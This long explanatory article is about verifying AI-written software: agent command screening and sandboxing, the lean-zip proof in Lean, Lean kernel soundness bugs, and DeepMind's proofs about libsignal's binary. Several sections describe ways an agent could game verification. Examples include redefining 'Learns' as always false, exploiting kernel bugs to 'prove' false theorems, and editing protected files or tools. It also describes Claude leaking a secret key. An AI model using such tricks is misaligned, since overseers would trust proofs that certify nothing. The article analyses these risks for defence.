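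Meijer speaks of agents generating proofs, but in the examples a separate tool analyses the plan, so the method is closer to the eBPF verifier than to Necula's. The article reports no experiments. Meijer claims that checking in advance makes violations impossible, but this is true only of violations that the policy covers. The email policy restricts one tool, so an agent with another tool that posts to a website could leak the summary there. Fixing the plan in advance also suits some tasks badly. An agent tracking down a bug usually can't plan its steps before it has seen the first error message.

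### Commands that arrive without a proof

Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands and tools written by strangers, which come with no proof. One option is to screen each command before it runs. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that allows, warns about or denies each command. It judges every command separately, so it can't catch harm that comes from a combination. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, describe an agent that copies a configuration file into a new project and later publishes the project on GitHub. Each action is reasonable on its own, but if the file contains a secret API key, the agent has published the key. They saw Claude 4.5 Haiku do this.

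Their prototype, built at Brown University, combines an admission check with run-time checks. A program analyses a tool's source code and lists every kind of effect it can have. In one example, the analysis reveals that a tool described as writing text to a file also sends usage statistics over the network. The user's software can then refuse the tool when the user is working on confidential code.

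Like TACIT's types, the analysis can't determine which file the tool will write. On its own, it would have to reject every file-writing tool whenever some paths are off limits. So the tool's developer wraps each file or network operation in a small sandbox, which receives a policy for that particular call and checks the actual path. The analysis confirms that no effect bypasses these sandboxes and that the tool can't alter the policy before it reaches them. A program thus verifies what Kamran and colleagues assumed, that everything passes through a checked interface.

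Shell commands run inside a utility called `try`, which holds back all file changes until the command exits and then compares them with the policy. A refused command leaves the real files unchanged. Network requests can't be held back this way, so they go through a proxy that allows only certain domains. If the software refuses a later command in a chain, the effects of the earlier ones remain, which Adam and colleagues list as an open problem.

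Tests of the prototype covered three scenarios: writing a configuration file, working on confidential code, and publishing a project. Each scenario had a harmless version and a harmful one.

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with a fixed policy | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

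Six recorded sessions, in scenarios the researchers chose, show that the combination can work but give little evidence of how often it would. The prototype also assumes that someone supplies the right policy for every call, including whether a file contains secrets, and this is probably the hardest part. It handles only tools written in Rust, whose strict types make the analysis reliable, but many tools are written in Python or JavaScript. When a tool runs on someone else's server, the user also needs evidence that the server is running the analyzed code.

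The analysis stops wherever a tool starts a shell command, so the prototype relies on `try` and the proxy there. The Atlas group at the same university, Brown, has since worked on that gap with Sash, which works out a shell script's effects before it runs. Sash won a best-paper award in October 2026.

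## Correctness by proof: the lean-zip compression library

In 2026 Claude agents wrote a proof of functional correctness for lean-zip, a compression library that other people can build into their own programs. Such a proof has to cover what the program is for, which a proof that code stays within limits can leave out.

De Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* describes an experiment run by Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. The starting point was zlib, a C library for lossless compression that many systems include. Claude, with no special training in theorem proving, first wrote a readable Lean version of zlib's compression format, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then proved the library's main properties and began a faster version. A proof that the two versions are equivalent is to follow.

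*Why Lean?* (2026), a blog post that examines the repository, counts about 660 AI-assisted sessions between February and April and 20,606 lines in the specification files. Accounts differ on how much Morrison had to do. De Moura writes of "minimal human guidance", while *Why Lean?* credits the human expert with deciding what to prove and diagnosing the hardest failures. Senjak (2018), in *An Implementation of Deflate in Coq*, had already worked on the format by hand in a proof language for a doctoral thesis.

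### Programs and proofs in one language

Lean's types can describe values precisely. For example, the type `{ba : ByteArray // ba.size = n}` contains only arrays of exactly `n` bytes, so a function that returns this type must include a proof that its result has the right length.

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a blog post by a programmer who wrote a decompressor in Lean, gives an example of why this helps. One kind of compressed block holds a single byte, which the program reads as element 0 of an array. If the array were empty, this read would cause undefined behaviour in C and a panic in Rust. In Lean, the programmer can prove that such a block always contains one byte, so the program needs no check at run time.

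In Lean, a theorem is a type, and a proof is a value of that type. Agents rarely write out every step of a proof. They use tactics, commands such as `simp` (simplify) that generate the steps. Lean's kernel, a few thousand lines of code, checks the finished proof, so a bug in a tactic or a mistake by the agent should only lead to a rejection. De Moura's lecture slides (*Lean*, 2026) give a small example. A number $n$ is odd if $n=2k+1$ for some $k$, so an agent can prove that 3 is odd by supplying $k=1$. If it supplies $k=2$, the result is 5 and Lean rejects the proof.

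An agent that gets stuck can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean will continue with a warning. The finished lean-zip contains no `sorry`.

### The main theorem

With shorter names, the main theorem in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* is:

```lean
theorem roundtrip (d : ByteArray) (l : UInt8) (h : d.size < 2^30) :
    decompressSingle (compress d l) = .ok d
```

- The first line names the theorem and introduces two variables, the data `d` and the compression level `l`. The theorem holds for every array of bytes and every level from 0 to 255, although the library's levels only run from 0 to 9.
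- `h` is a condition. The data must be shorter than $2^{30}$ = 1,073,741,824 bytes, or 1 GB.
- `compress d l` is the compressed data, which `decompressSingle` then decompresses. The compressor's full name in lean-zip is `ZlibEncode.compress`.
- `= .ok d` means that decompression succeeds and returns exactly the original bytes. The function can also return an error, and the theorem rules that out here.

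With $C$ for the compressor, $D$ for the decompressor and $|d|$ for the length of $d$ in bytes, the theorem is

$$\forall d\ \forall \ell:\quad |d|<2^{30}\ \Rightarrow\ D(C(d,\ell))=\mathrm{ok}(d)$$

There are $2^{8192}$ different inputs of just one kilobyte, far more than any test suite could try.

De Moura calls the 1 GB limit an artifact of the proof. Claude gave the decompressor a budget of steps so that Lean could verify that it always stops, and chose a limit large enough to finish the proof. *Why Lean?* describes the limit as a deliberate guard against zip bombs, small files that expand to an enormous size. In a later version of the theorem, presented in slides from Lean, the caller chooses the maximum output size, and the theorem holds for any data that fits.

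### Functions that only copy

These two functions satisfy the same theorem:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompressSingle (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data
```

The first returns its input unchanged, and the second returns its input marked as a success. The proof is one word, `rfl`, which means the two sides are equal by definition.

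Requiring the compressed data to be shorter doesn't fix this, because no lossless compressor can shorten every input. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but the number of shorter strings is only

$$2^0+2^1+\dots+2^{n-1}=2^n-1$$

so two inputs would have to share an output, and the decompressor couldn't tell them apart. A workable requirement would have to concern typical data, which is hard to define.

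Users mostly need lean-zip to follow the real format so that other programs can read its files, and other theorems help with this. *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, an agent guide with theorem names that match lean-zip's, outlines the method. A reference decoder treats the compressed data as a plain list of bits. For each block, it reads one bit that marks whether the block is the last, two bits for its type, and then its contents. For each compression method, the agents prove that the reference decoder recovers the original data from the compressor's output. They then connect the fast decoder to the reference decoder.

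*Why Lean?*, which relies partly on Claude Code's reading of the repository, lists some of the steps in the proof. One theorem shows that the fast reader, which tracks a byte position and a bit offset, matches the list of bits at every point. Off-by-one errors are common in such code and hard to find. Another theorem shows that in every valid code table, no code word is the beginning of a longer one, so the decoder can always tell where a word ends. The theorem for gzip, a related format, combines about 15 such results.

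The copying functions would fail these proofs, because the reference decoder can't recover the data from an unchanged copy. But the reference decoder also has to match RFC 1951, the public document that defines the format, and no theorem can establish this because the document is in English. If Claude had misread one entry in the document's table of lengths and used the wrong value throughout, every theorem would still hold, but other programs would misread some of lean-zip's files.

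Tests can catch such a mistake if some of the test files come from other software. De Moura reports that the Lean version passed zlib's own test suite. The package also includes bindings to the C library, so anyone can compress data with one implementation and decompress it with the other.

The examples in the README of kim-em's *lean-zip* call `Zlib.compress`, which appears to be a binding to the C library, but the theorem covers `ZlibEncode.compress`. A developer who copies an example may therefore run none of the proved code.

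### 105,823,818 fuzzing runs

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes a test of lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Gopinathan removed the theorems, documentation and C bindings from a copy of the library so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code had proofs and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours with tools that detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 hostile files based on known zlib vulnerabilities.

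In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Lean itself is probably the main reason, because the round-trip theorem doesn't cover memory safety and the fuzzers found no memory errors in the unproved parts either. The campaign did find two bugs.

One bug was in the archive parser, which reads ZIP files and has no theorems proved about it. A ZIP file records the size of each compressed file inside it, and the parser requested that much memory without checking whether the number was plausible. A 156-byte ZIP file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. The standard `unzip` program compares the recorded size with the actual file before allocating memory.

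This is a missing specification. For every ZIP file $z$ and every entry $e$ in it, someone could have required

$$\mathrm{requested}(e)\le |z|$$

and Claude couldn't have proved this without adding the check. Lean doesn't prompt anyone to write such a requirement, because its logic treats memory as unlimited. Even a proved function can run out of memory on a small machine.

The other bug was a heap overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To create an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24+n$ bytes. It computes the sum in 64 bits, where numbers wrap around to zero after $2^{64}-1$. For the largest possible $n$, the result is

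$$24+(2^{64}-1)\equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read far more into them. The runtime belongs to the trusted base, and the theorems concern lean-zip's definitions in Lean, so no proof about lean-zip could have exposed this. Gopinathan reported the bug, and a fix was soon under review.

Gopinathan's article explains that both bugs were outside what Lean had proved, so its title is a little unfair to Lean. The bugs still matter to a user whose server crashes. Gopinathan compares the result with CompCert, whose bugs were also in the unproved parts.

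The README lists two more gaps. When lean-zip extracts an archive, it creates the directories and then writes the files. A local attacker could replace a directory with a symbolic link between the two steps, much as in the C file reader described in the first section. Lean's standard library lacks the system calls that would prevent this. The streaming functions also have no limit on their output, so callers have to guard against zip bombs themselves.

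### False proofs that Lean accepted

A Lean proof is only as reliable as the kernel that checks it, and in July 2026 researchers found two ways to make that kernel accept proofs of false statements.

Patrick Hulin found such a bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attack would need a malicious metaprogram, which is Lean code that runs while Lean processes a project. Such code already had cruder ways to interfere with Lean, so the bug added little to what an attacker could already do.

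The other was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. Gopinathan traced this to a bug in the kernel and reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. A hostile agent could use such a bug to "prove" the round-trip theorem for a library that corrupts every file.

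The kernel had failed to check part of certain data-type definitions. Ordinary Lean code couldn't exploit this because an earlier stage catches the error, but a metaprogram could bypass that stage. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post with long extracts from de Moura's account, records that the developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. De Moura stressed that the mistake was in the implementation, not in Lean's logic.

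The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) recommends rechecking existing proofs on a repaired kernel. This applies to lean-zip, which used Lean 4.29.1, one of the affected versions. There is no sign that Claude exploited the bug there, but the advisory quotes de Moura as saying "This is going to keep happening", because AI models are very good at exploiting such bugs.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* revealed a different problem. Lean often replaces a function's logical definition with faster compiled code that is supposed to give the same answers, but for one text-handling function the answers differed on extreme inputs. Lean also lets a proof run compiled code and accept its output as fact, so Trail of Bits combined the two answers into a contradiction and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from it in a few lines.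 Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the problem within about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

### How to check a proof from an agent

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and describes increasingly strict checks. A simple one is the command `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms. For an unfinished proof, the command also lists `sorryAx`, and for the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem it listed an extra axiom because the proof relied on compiled code. Kumar's false proof used no axioms, so this check didn't catch it.

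Listing axioms also doesn't reveal mismatches between a program's logical definitions and its compiled code. The theorems about lean-zip concern the definitions, but users run the compiled code. If the two disagreed about some operation that lean-zip uses, the compiled library could return the wrong bytes even though the theorems were true and the list of axioms was clean.

A tool called comparator does a stricter check. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the agent's project in a sandbox, because building a Lean project can run its code. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the project proves the same statement using only permitted axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again. The sandbox protects the user's machine, so it doesn't matter where the agent worked. Hulin's bug did not affect comparator, but the one Kumar used did, because comparator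 relied on the same kernel.

Independent kernels address that weakness. The best known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Kumar's proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel, so nanoda accepted it too. Brossard concludes from this that rechecking with a second kernel wasn't enough. But the version of nanoda that accepted the proof was a week old. Its developers had already fixed the bug, so the current version would have rejected the proof.

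An attacker therefore needs one proof that every kernel accepts, which is harder but evidently possible. The kernels also have to be independent. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developers had ported that part of the code. The Lean Kernel Arena now tests checkers on both valid and invalid proofs. Comparator can use additional kernels, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry.

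### Who should control the verifier

De Moura argues that the verifier must be separate from the AI that writes the code, because the AI may be a hostile generator, as described in the first section. He sees a conflict of interest when one company supplies both, so he wants the verifier to be open source and outside any single vendor's control.

The security part of this argument is convincing, since one compromised company could otherwise supply both a flawed program and a checker that approves it. The conflict of interest matters less if customers can check the proof with a kernel they choose. De Moura also has a stake in the answer, because he created Lean. He works for Amazon Web Services, according to Lean FRO's *About*, and Amazon uses Lean to verify some of its software. Lean's open code and competing kernels protect users better than the independence of the people who run it.

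A separate kernel also doesn't help if the agent writes the specification. In the workflow de Moura describes, a designer states a property and the AI turns it into a formal statement. *Why Lean?* asks who audits an agent that writes both the specification and the proof, since a manipulated model could deliberately leave a hole in the specification.

De Moura answers that people must read the formal statement and confirm that it is what they meant. This may not take long. *Why Lean?* cites an estimate, from a paper on a tool called Lean Atlas, that 95% to 99% of a Lean codebase needs no human review. If that held for lean-zip's 20,606 lines, a reviewer would have to read roughly 200 to 1,000 of them.

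A simple program can sometimes serve as the specification. De Moura wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every element of a tree. He asked an AI for a version that wouldn't run out of stack space on deep trees, with a proof that the two always give the same result. The AI wrote 70 lines of code and proof, but De Moura needed to understand only his original function.

### What proofs cost before and after AI

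Before AI, the standard example of a large proof was seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that, as of 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of C. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. For most software, the expected cost of bugs was lower than the cost of proving their absence. Users also bear much of the cost of bugs, which gives developers less reason to pay for proofs.

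Kleppmann argues that AI will remove this barrier. Language models often make things up, but this does little harm in a proof because the checker rejects the mistake and the model tries again. People could then stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces. The remaining difficulty would be writing the specification, which Kleppmann considers much easier than writing the proof.

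The evidence since then mostly supports the claim about cost. ImperialViolet describes how several models proved a theorem about the decoding tables in Zstandard, a newer compression format. Part of the theorem is that, for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads to that next state. The models finished in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The Lean slides describe a larger proof, in which Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the memory-safety checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. This took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months, though Sergey still had to supply the new proof ideas.

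Proving code correct still takes much more work than writing it, though the labor has become far cheaper. The seL4 team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and code. The ratio was similar for lean-zip, whose agents, according to *Why Lean?*, wrote the decompressor in 4 sessions and needed 25 to prove it correct.

Kleppmann's claim that it is "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker looks too strong after July 2026. It still holds for honest mistakes, because Kumar's proof relied on definitions that nobody would write by accident.

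### Reasons for doubt

lean-zip may be an unusually easy case. De Moura himself describes zlib as a sequential algorithm with a clear written standard, simpler than a database or a distributed system. ImperialViolet's author raises the possibility that proof effort grows so quickly with the size of a program that even current models can't keep up. The Fermat result weakens this worry, since Anthropic's genuine formalization of the theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean. But mathematicians don't change Fermat's Last Theorem every week, whereas programmers constantly change their software, and each change can break proofs elsewhere. Maintaining lean-zip's proofs already took some effort. The agents needed 30 pull requests to replace about 129 uses of a tactic that tends to break when Lean's library changes.

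Speed is another obstacle. The Zstandard decoder written in Lean was ten times slower than the standard tool, though its author calls it a toy. De Moura compares Lean's general performance with that of Haskell and OCaml, also high-level languages, and expects AI to write faster versions with proofs that they match the simple ones. Until such versions exist, many companies will probably keep using the C library, which the proof doesn't cover.

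Proving code correct seems to reduce the total number of vulnerabilities. Fuzzers found only two bugs in and beneath lean-zip, and fixing the one in the Lean runtime benefits every Lean program. *Why Lean?* suggests instead that proving one layer correct mostly just moves the vulnerabilities to its boundaries. Its example is Clean, a library for proving cryptographic circuits correct, where the step that exports a finished circuit has no proof and attackers will look for bugs.

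The hardest problem is probably that most software has no equation like $D(C(d,\ell))=\mathrm{ok}(d)$. Compression has an obvious inverse, while a web shop or a payroll system has many rules that its owners have never written down. Kleppmann expects AI to help by translating between English and formal statements, and considers the risk of losing details in translation manageable. That is reasonable for independent mistakes, but less reassuring when the same model writes the program, the formal statement and the English explanation. A model that misread the RFC's table of lengths could tell its user that the wrong value is correct.

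## Correctness down to machine code: Signal's encryption library

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs about the compiled machine code of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The theorems about lean-zip don't cover compiled machine code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how AI agents wrote the proofs and, with human guidance, the specifications.

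Although the agents did not write libsignal, the method also applies to AI-written code, because it starts from a finished binary (the file of instructions that a processor runs) and works the same way whoever wrote the source. A company could in principle require such a proof for a program that an agent delivers. The proofs are themselves AI-written code, about 6.5 million lines of it, so DeepMind needed a way to accept its agents' work without reading most of it.

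### What Signal promises its users

A Signal conversation begins with a handshake called PQXDH, in which two phones agree on a shared secret. It works even if the recipient is offline, because the recipient's phone has already left the necessary public keys on a server. After that, a procedure called the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys. In its simplest part, each phone holds a chain key $c_i$ and puts it through a one-way function $F$ for every message:

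$$(c_{i+1},\,k_i)=F(c_i)$$

The phone encrypts the message with $k_i$ and then deletes both $k_i$ and $c_i$. A thief who later copies $c_{i+1}$ from the phone can't run $F$ backward to find $k_i$, so earlier messages stay secret, a property called forward secrecy.

The thief can still run $F$ forward and read the messages that follow. So the phones keep exchanging fresh key material and mixing it into the chain, and eventually the thief can no longer decrypt new messages. This property, called post-compromise security, helps only if the thief has lost access to the phone. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that Signal's documentation treats an attacker who keeps access to the secrets as a separate case.

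DeepMind's proofs cover both of these properties, the secrecy of the handshake, and authentication, which means that a message really comes from the person it seems to come from. They use two methods. A symbolic proof treats encryption as a perfect box that nobody can open without the key, and considers every way an attacker could intercept, replay or recombine messages. A computational proof allows the attacker to run any algorithm on the actual bits, within a limit on computing time. It usually takes the form of a game. The attacker $A$ picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and guesses which it is. Guessing at random succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

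$$\mathrm{Adv}(A)=\left|\Pr[A\text{ guesses correctly}]-\tfrac12\right|$$

A typical theorem then shows that

$$\mathrm{Adv}(A)\le\sum_j n_j\,\mathrm{Adv}_j(B_j)$$

Here $B_j$ is an attacker on one building block of the protocol, such as its hash function, and $n_j$ is a count such as the number of messages. If the building blocks are secure, an attacker can gain only a small advantage against the protocol.

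According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs consider only attackers with ordinary computers. The proof against a future quantum attacker is symbolic and covers only the secrecy of the handshake. The protection against quantum computers is therefore less well supported than the rest.

### From a model of the processor to an accepted proof

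According to the Tom's Hardware article *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the researchers chose the scope and wrote instructions that prepared agents for particular jobs, such as writing specifications, proving theorems or coordinating other agents.

Agents then drafted a model of the machine in Lean. It defines the instructions of AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of Arm processors, along with registers, memory, system calls and Linux processes. Each instruction becomes a rule that turns one state of the machine into the next. For `add x0, x1, x2`, the rule sets register `x0` to

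$$(x_1+x_2)\bmod 2^{64}$$

moves on to the next instruction and leaves everything else alone. At this stage nobody had proved anything about Signal.

Researchers then worked with several models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one, according to DeepMind's account in ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026).

Agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon then wrote the proofs without step-by-step guidance. About 1.2 million lines concern the reasoning behind the protocol, and about 5.3 million connect that reasoning to the instructions in the binary. In simplified form, let $\mathrm{Runs}_M(B)$ be the message exchanges that a binary $B$ can produce in the machine model $M$, and $\mathrm{Runs}(P)$ those that the protocol $P$ allows. The larger part of the work shows that

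$$\mathrm{Runs}_M(B)\subseteq\mathrm{Runs}(P)$$

and the smaller part shows that every exchange in $\mathrm{Runs}(P)$ is secure. Together they imply that the binary is secure in the model. Four-fifths of the proof text thus went into the link between design and code. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that nobody had previously made this link for the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

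The last component is a gatekeeper. It accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the specification the humans approved.

### How an agent could succeed without proving anything

An agent whose only task is to make Lean accept a file may find it easier to change the question than to answer it. Suppose an approved specification says that an attacker never learns a message. An agent that can edit the definitions could submit this:

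```lean
def Learns (r : Run) (m : Message) : Prop := False

theorem secrecy (r : Run) (m : Message) : ¬ Learns r m :=
  fun h => h
```

The text of the theorem is unchanged, but the agent has redefined `Learns` to be always false. It should be true when the attacker in run `r` obtains message `m`. The theorem now holds for every program, including one that posts each message on a public website. A gatekeeper that compared only the text of the theorem would miss this, so it has to compare the definitions too.

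*AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of online tools for Lean, explains why compiling a file is a poor test of an AI-written proof. Lean lets users add macros, tactics, metaprograms and axioms, and any of these can make a file compile without proving the intended statement. AXLE therefore includes a stricter tool that, like comparator in the previous section, checks the agent's work against a separate statement file and a short list of allowed axioms. Unlike comparator, it doesn't recheck every declaration from scratch, which saves time but means a metaprogram could still add a declaration that the kernel never checked.

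Other projects have added their own precautions. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), about a result in quantum complexity theory, describes a check that regenerates the target statement and requires it to match the certified copy byte for byte. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes eight checks on an agent system called CryptoProver. They look for proof obligations the agent has removed, edits to files it was supposed to leave alone, changes to the tools, and proofs it has recovered from the project's version history. A recovered proof is as valid as an original one, so it doesn't make the code less correct, but it matters to researchers who want to know what the agent can do by itself.

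A bug in Lean could also change a statement without any agent intending it. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports work on verifying software for its blockchain, points out that a program called the elaborator translates what people write in Lean into the simpler language that the kernel checks. A bug in the elaborator can't make the kernel accept a false theorem, but it could give the kernel a different theorem from the one on the page, with a valid proof.

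### 26,000 lines

The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model, which the kernel can't verify. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) called the result good news, and a reader of the blog asked who was going to read six million lines, given that a paperback has about 10,000. Only the 26,000 lines need careful human reading, and they would fill fewer than three paperbacks.

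DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), contains two different line counts. Its one-sentence description, which search engines can display, has "over three million lines", while the text of the post, as Schneier quotes it, has over six million. The larger figure agrees with the paper and with the split between protocol and binary. The smaller one is probably an early count that nobody updated.

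The agents also audited the finished work and flagged about 1% of it for a second look by humans. If this means 1% of all the Lean code, the experts had about 65,000 lines to review. Such an audit can catch honest mistakes, but a hostile agent would not flag a line it wanted to hide. Protection against such an agent has to come from people reading every trusted line, whether or not the agents flagged it.

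The researchers spent most of their effort on specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes the paper's remark that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The researchers also called writing specifications against real code a stress test for the literature, which suggests published descriptions of the protocol left some questions unanswered.

Succinct, a company that builds cryptographic proof systems, reports a similar division of labor in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. Claude proved the theorems, while the humans spent most of their time reviewing statements and definitions over dozens of rounds. This takes little work for a theorem of a few lines, but for a full cryptographic protocol it can mean auditing a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct had Claude prepare a document with an English version of each statement beside the Lean source. This made the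 review much easier, but the document helps only if Claude's English is accurate.

DeepMind's project took four weeks, while expert teams have needed years for smaller programs. The comparison slightly favors DeepMind, because Signal's own earlier verification of parts of the code sped up the analysis, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica. DeepMind did not charge Signal for the work or disclose what it cost.

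### Two old bugs

The researchers also put two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago back into test copies of the code. In both cases the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered binary $B'$ was insecure. In the notation above, they proved

$$\exists\,r\in\mathrm{Runs}_M(B'):\ r\text{ is not secure}$$

This is much more informative than failing to prove that $B'$ is secure, since an agent can fail just because it ran out of time or ideas.

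The test mainly provides evidence about the specifications. If `Learns` were always false, no program could violate the secrecy theorem, so nobody could have proved the buggy binaries insecure. The violated theorems must therefore rule out some programs. Anthropic's advice to run a test suite on deliberately broken code, mentioned in the section on Rust, follows the same logic.

Two bugs are a small sample, though, and the researchers knew about both beforehand. Both violated symbolic theorems, so they do not test the computational ones. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of the current version of libsignal that they covered.

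### What the proofs leave out

The binary is a small command-line program linked with libsignal. The proofs cover one-to-one sessions and messages, but not the phone app. As Tom's Hardware points out, this kind of proof probably wouldn't catch code added to the app that copied each message before encryption. The protocol still protects messages from anyone who can only watch the network, so one reader of Schneier's blog goes too far in saying that without security at the endpoints "you've got worse than nothing".

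The proofs don't cover key generation, which everything else depends on. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes a change to the OpenSSL library in Debian, a version of Linux, that made cryptographic keys guessable. If a similar mistake affected the keys that libsignal starts with, an attacker could guess them and read the messages, even though all of DeepMind's theorems would still be true.

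The proofs also do not cover the code of low-level cryptographic components. According to Libnanews, the proofs represent each component by a contract, which states what it should do, and by assumptions about its strength. If a component's code has a bug that violates its contract, the conclusions that depend on that contract no longer follow.

The theorem applies only to one particular sequence of bytes. It does not cover WhatsApp, which uses the same protocol in a different program, and even the next release of libsignal will be a different binary that needs its own proof. Headlines made the result sound broader. ETV Bharat's headline credited AlphaProof Code with proving that WhatsApp's encryption works, and Tom's Hardware concluded that Signal is safe. According to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, Chaudhuri told Wired that there is "a long distance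 to go" before the method scales to all software. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, welcomed the work because earlier verification had covered smaller portions of the code.

### The machine as an assumption

The containers in which DeepMind's agents worked play no part in the theorem, so anyone can recheck it elsewhere. But the theorem does depend on a description of the place where the code will run. To conclude that the binary is secure on a real device, one needs

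$$\mathrm{Runs}_{\mathrm{real}}(B)\subseteq\mathrm{Runs}_M(B)$$

The model must allow everything the real machine can do with the binary. Lean can't check that it does, because a phone is a physical object.

A model that allows behavior the real machine can't produce makes the proofs harder but keeps them valid. If the model leaves out something the machine can do, a proof may not hold in practice. For example, when a Linux program asks the system to read 100 bytes, the system may return only 60. If the model had the system always return all 100, agents could prove a program correct even though it would sometimes treat 40 leftover bytes as part of a message on a real computer. CompCert's incomplete description of the PowerPC processor was this kind of error.

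DeepMind's model describes a Linux process on an Arm processor, so the theorem doesn't apply to iPhones, which have Arm processors but don't run Linux, or to most desktop computers, which have x86 processors. Unlike the small test program, libsignal on an Android phone shares its process with the rest of the app, including code that could write to the library's memory by mistake.

Other projects make similar assumptions. a16z crypto's *Reading a machine theorem*, about proofs for machine code in another proof system, lists the assumptions that remain, including the definitions of the x86 and AArch64 instructions and the hardware and operating system that run the proof checker. Kraken, a model of x86 processors that Lean presented in June 2026, is narrower than DeepMind's model because it is for sequential programs that compute with common registers and memory. One way to reduce the risk of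 a mistake in the processor description is to take the description from someone other than the prover. The Ethereum Foundation's project treats an existing description of the RISC-V instruction set, written in a specialist language called Sail, as its source of truth. A mistake in a shared description like that is more likely to be found because other people use it for other purposes.

A proof about source code would not need a model of the processor, but it would need other assumptions. zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic software, points out that Rust has no finished language definition, so for now the compiler's behavior determines what a Rust program means. Anyone who proves a theorem about Rust source has to write their own definition of the language and assume that the compiler matches it. A proof about the binary does not depend on the compiler, and neither does the eBPF verifier's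 check, because it examines bytecode.

### Signal Shot and cheaper proofs of source code

A separate project, Signal Shot, works from the source code. Signal, the Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation, a nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, run it and aim to verify both the protocol and its Rust implementation. In a talk, Tegmark describes the steps as writing formal specifications of the protocol, translating the Rust code into Lean, and proving the functions one at a time. His example is curve25519-dalek, a library for the elliptic-curve arithmetic that Signal's key exchanges use. A public map of the library shows how its functions depend on each other and which already have proofs, so contributors can see what is left to do.

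CryptoProver's agents verified curve25519-dalek and an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher using Verus, a verifier for Rust, without changing any executable code. One run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees. That figure excludes the human work of writing the contracts for the main functions and the trusted library of basic facts, both of which the agents received at the start. It also covers only a component, so it can't be compared directly with DeepMind's result for a whole protocol.

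The proof also covers only the portable version of the arithmetic. It does not cover the SIMD versions, which programs can use for speed on processors that can work on several numbers at once.

The two approaches could complement each other, because DeepMind's proofs assume the behavior of low-level cryptography and CryptoProver's proofs establish that sort of behavior. The proofs can't simply be combined, however, because one set is in Lean and concerns machine code, while the other is in Verus and concerns Rust.

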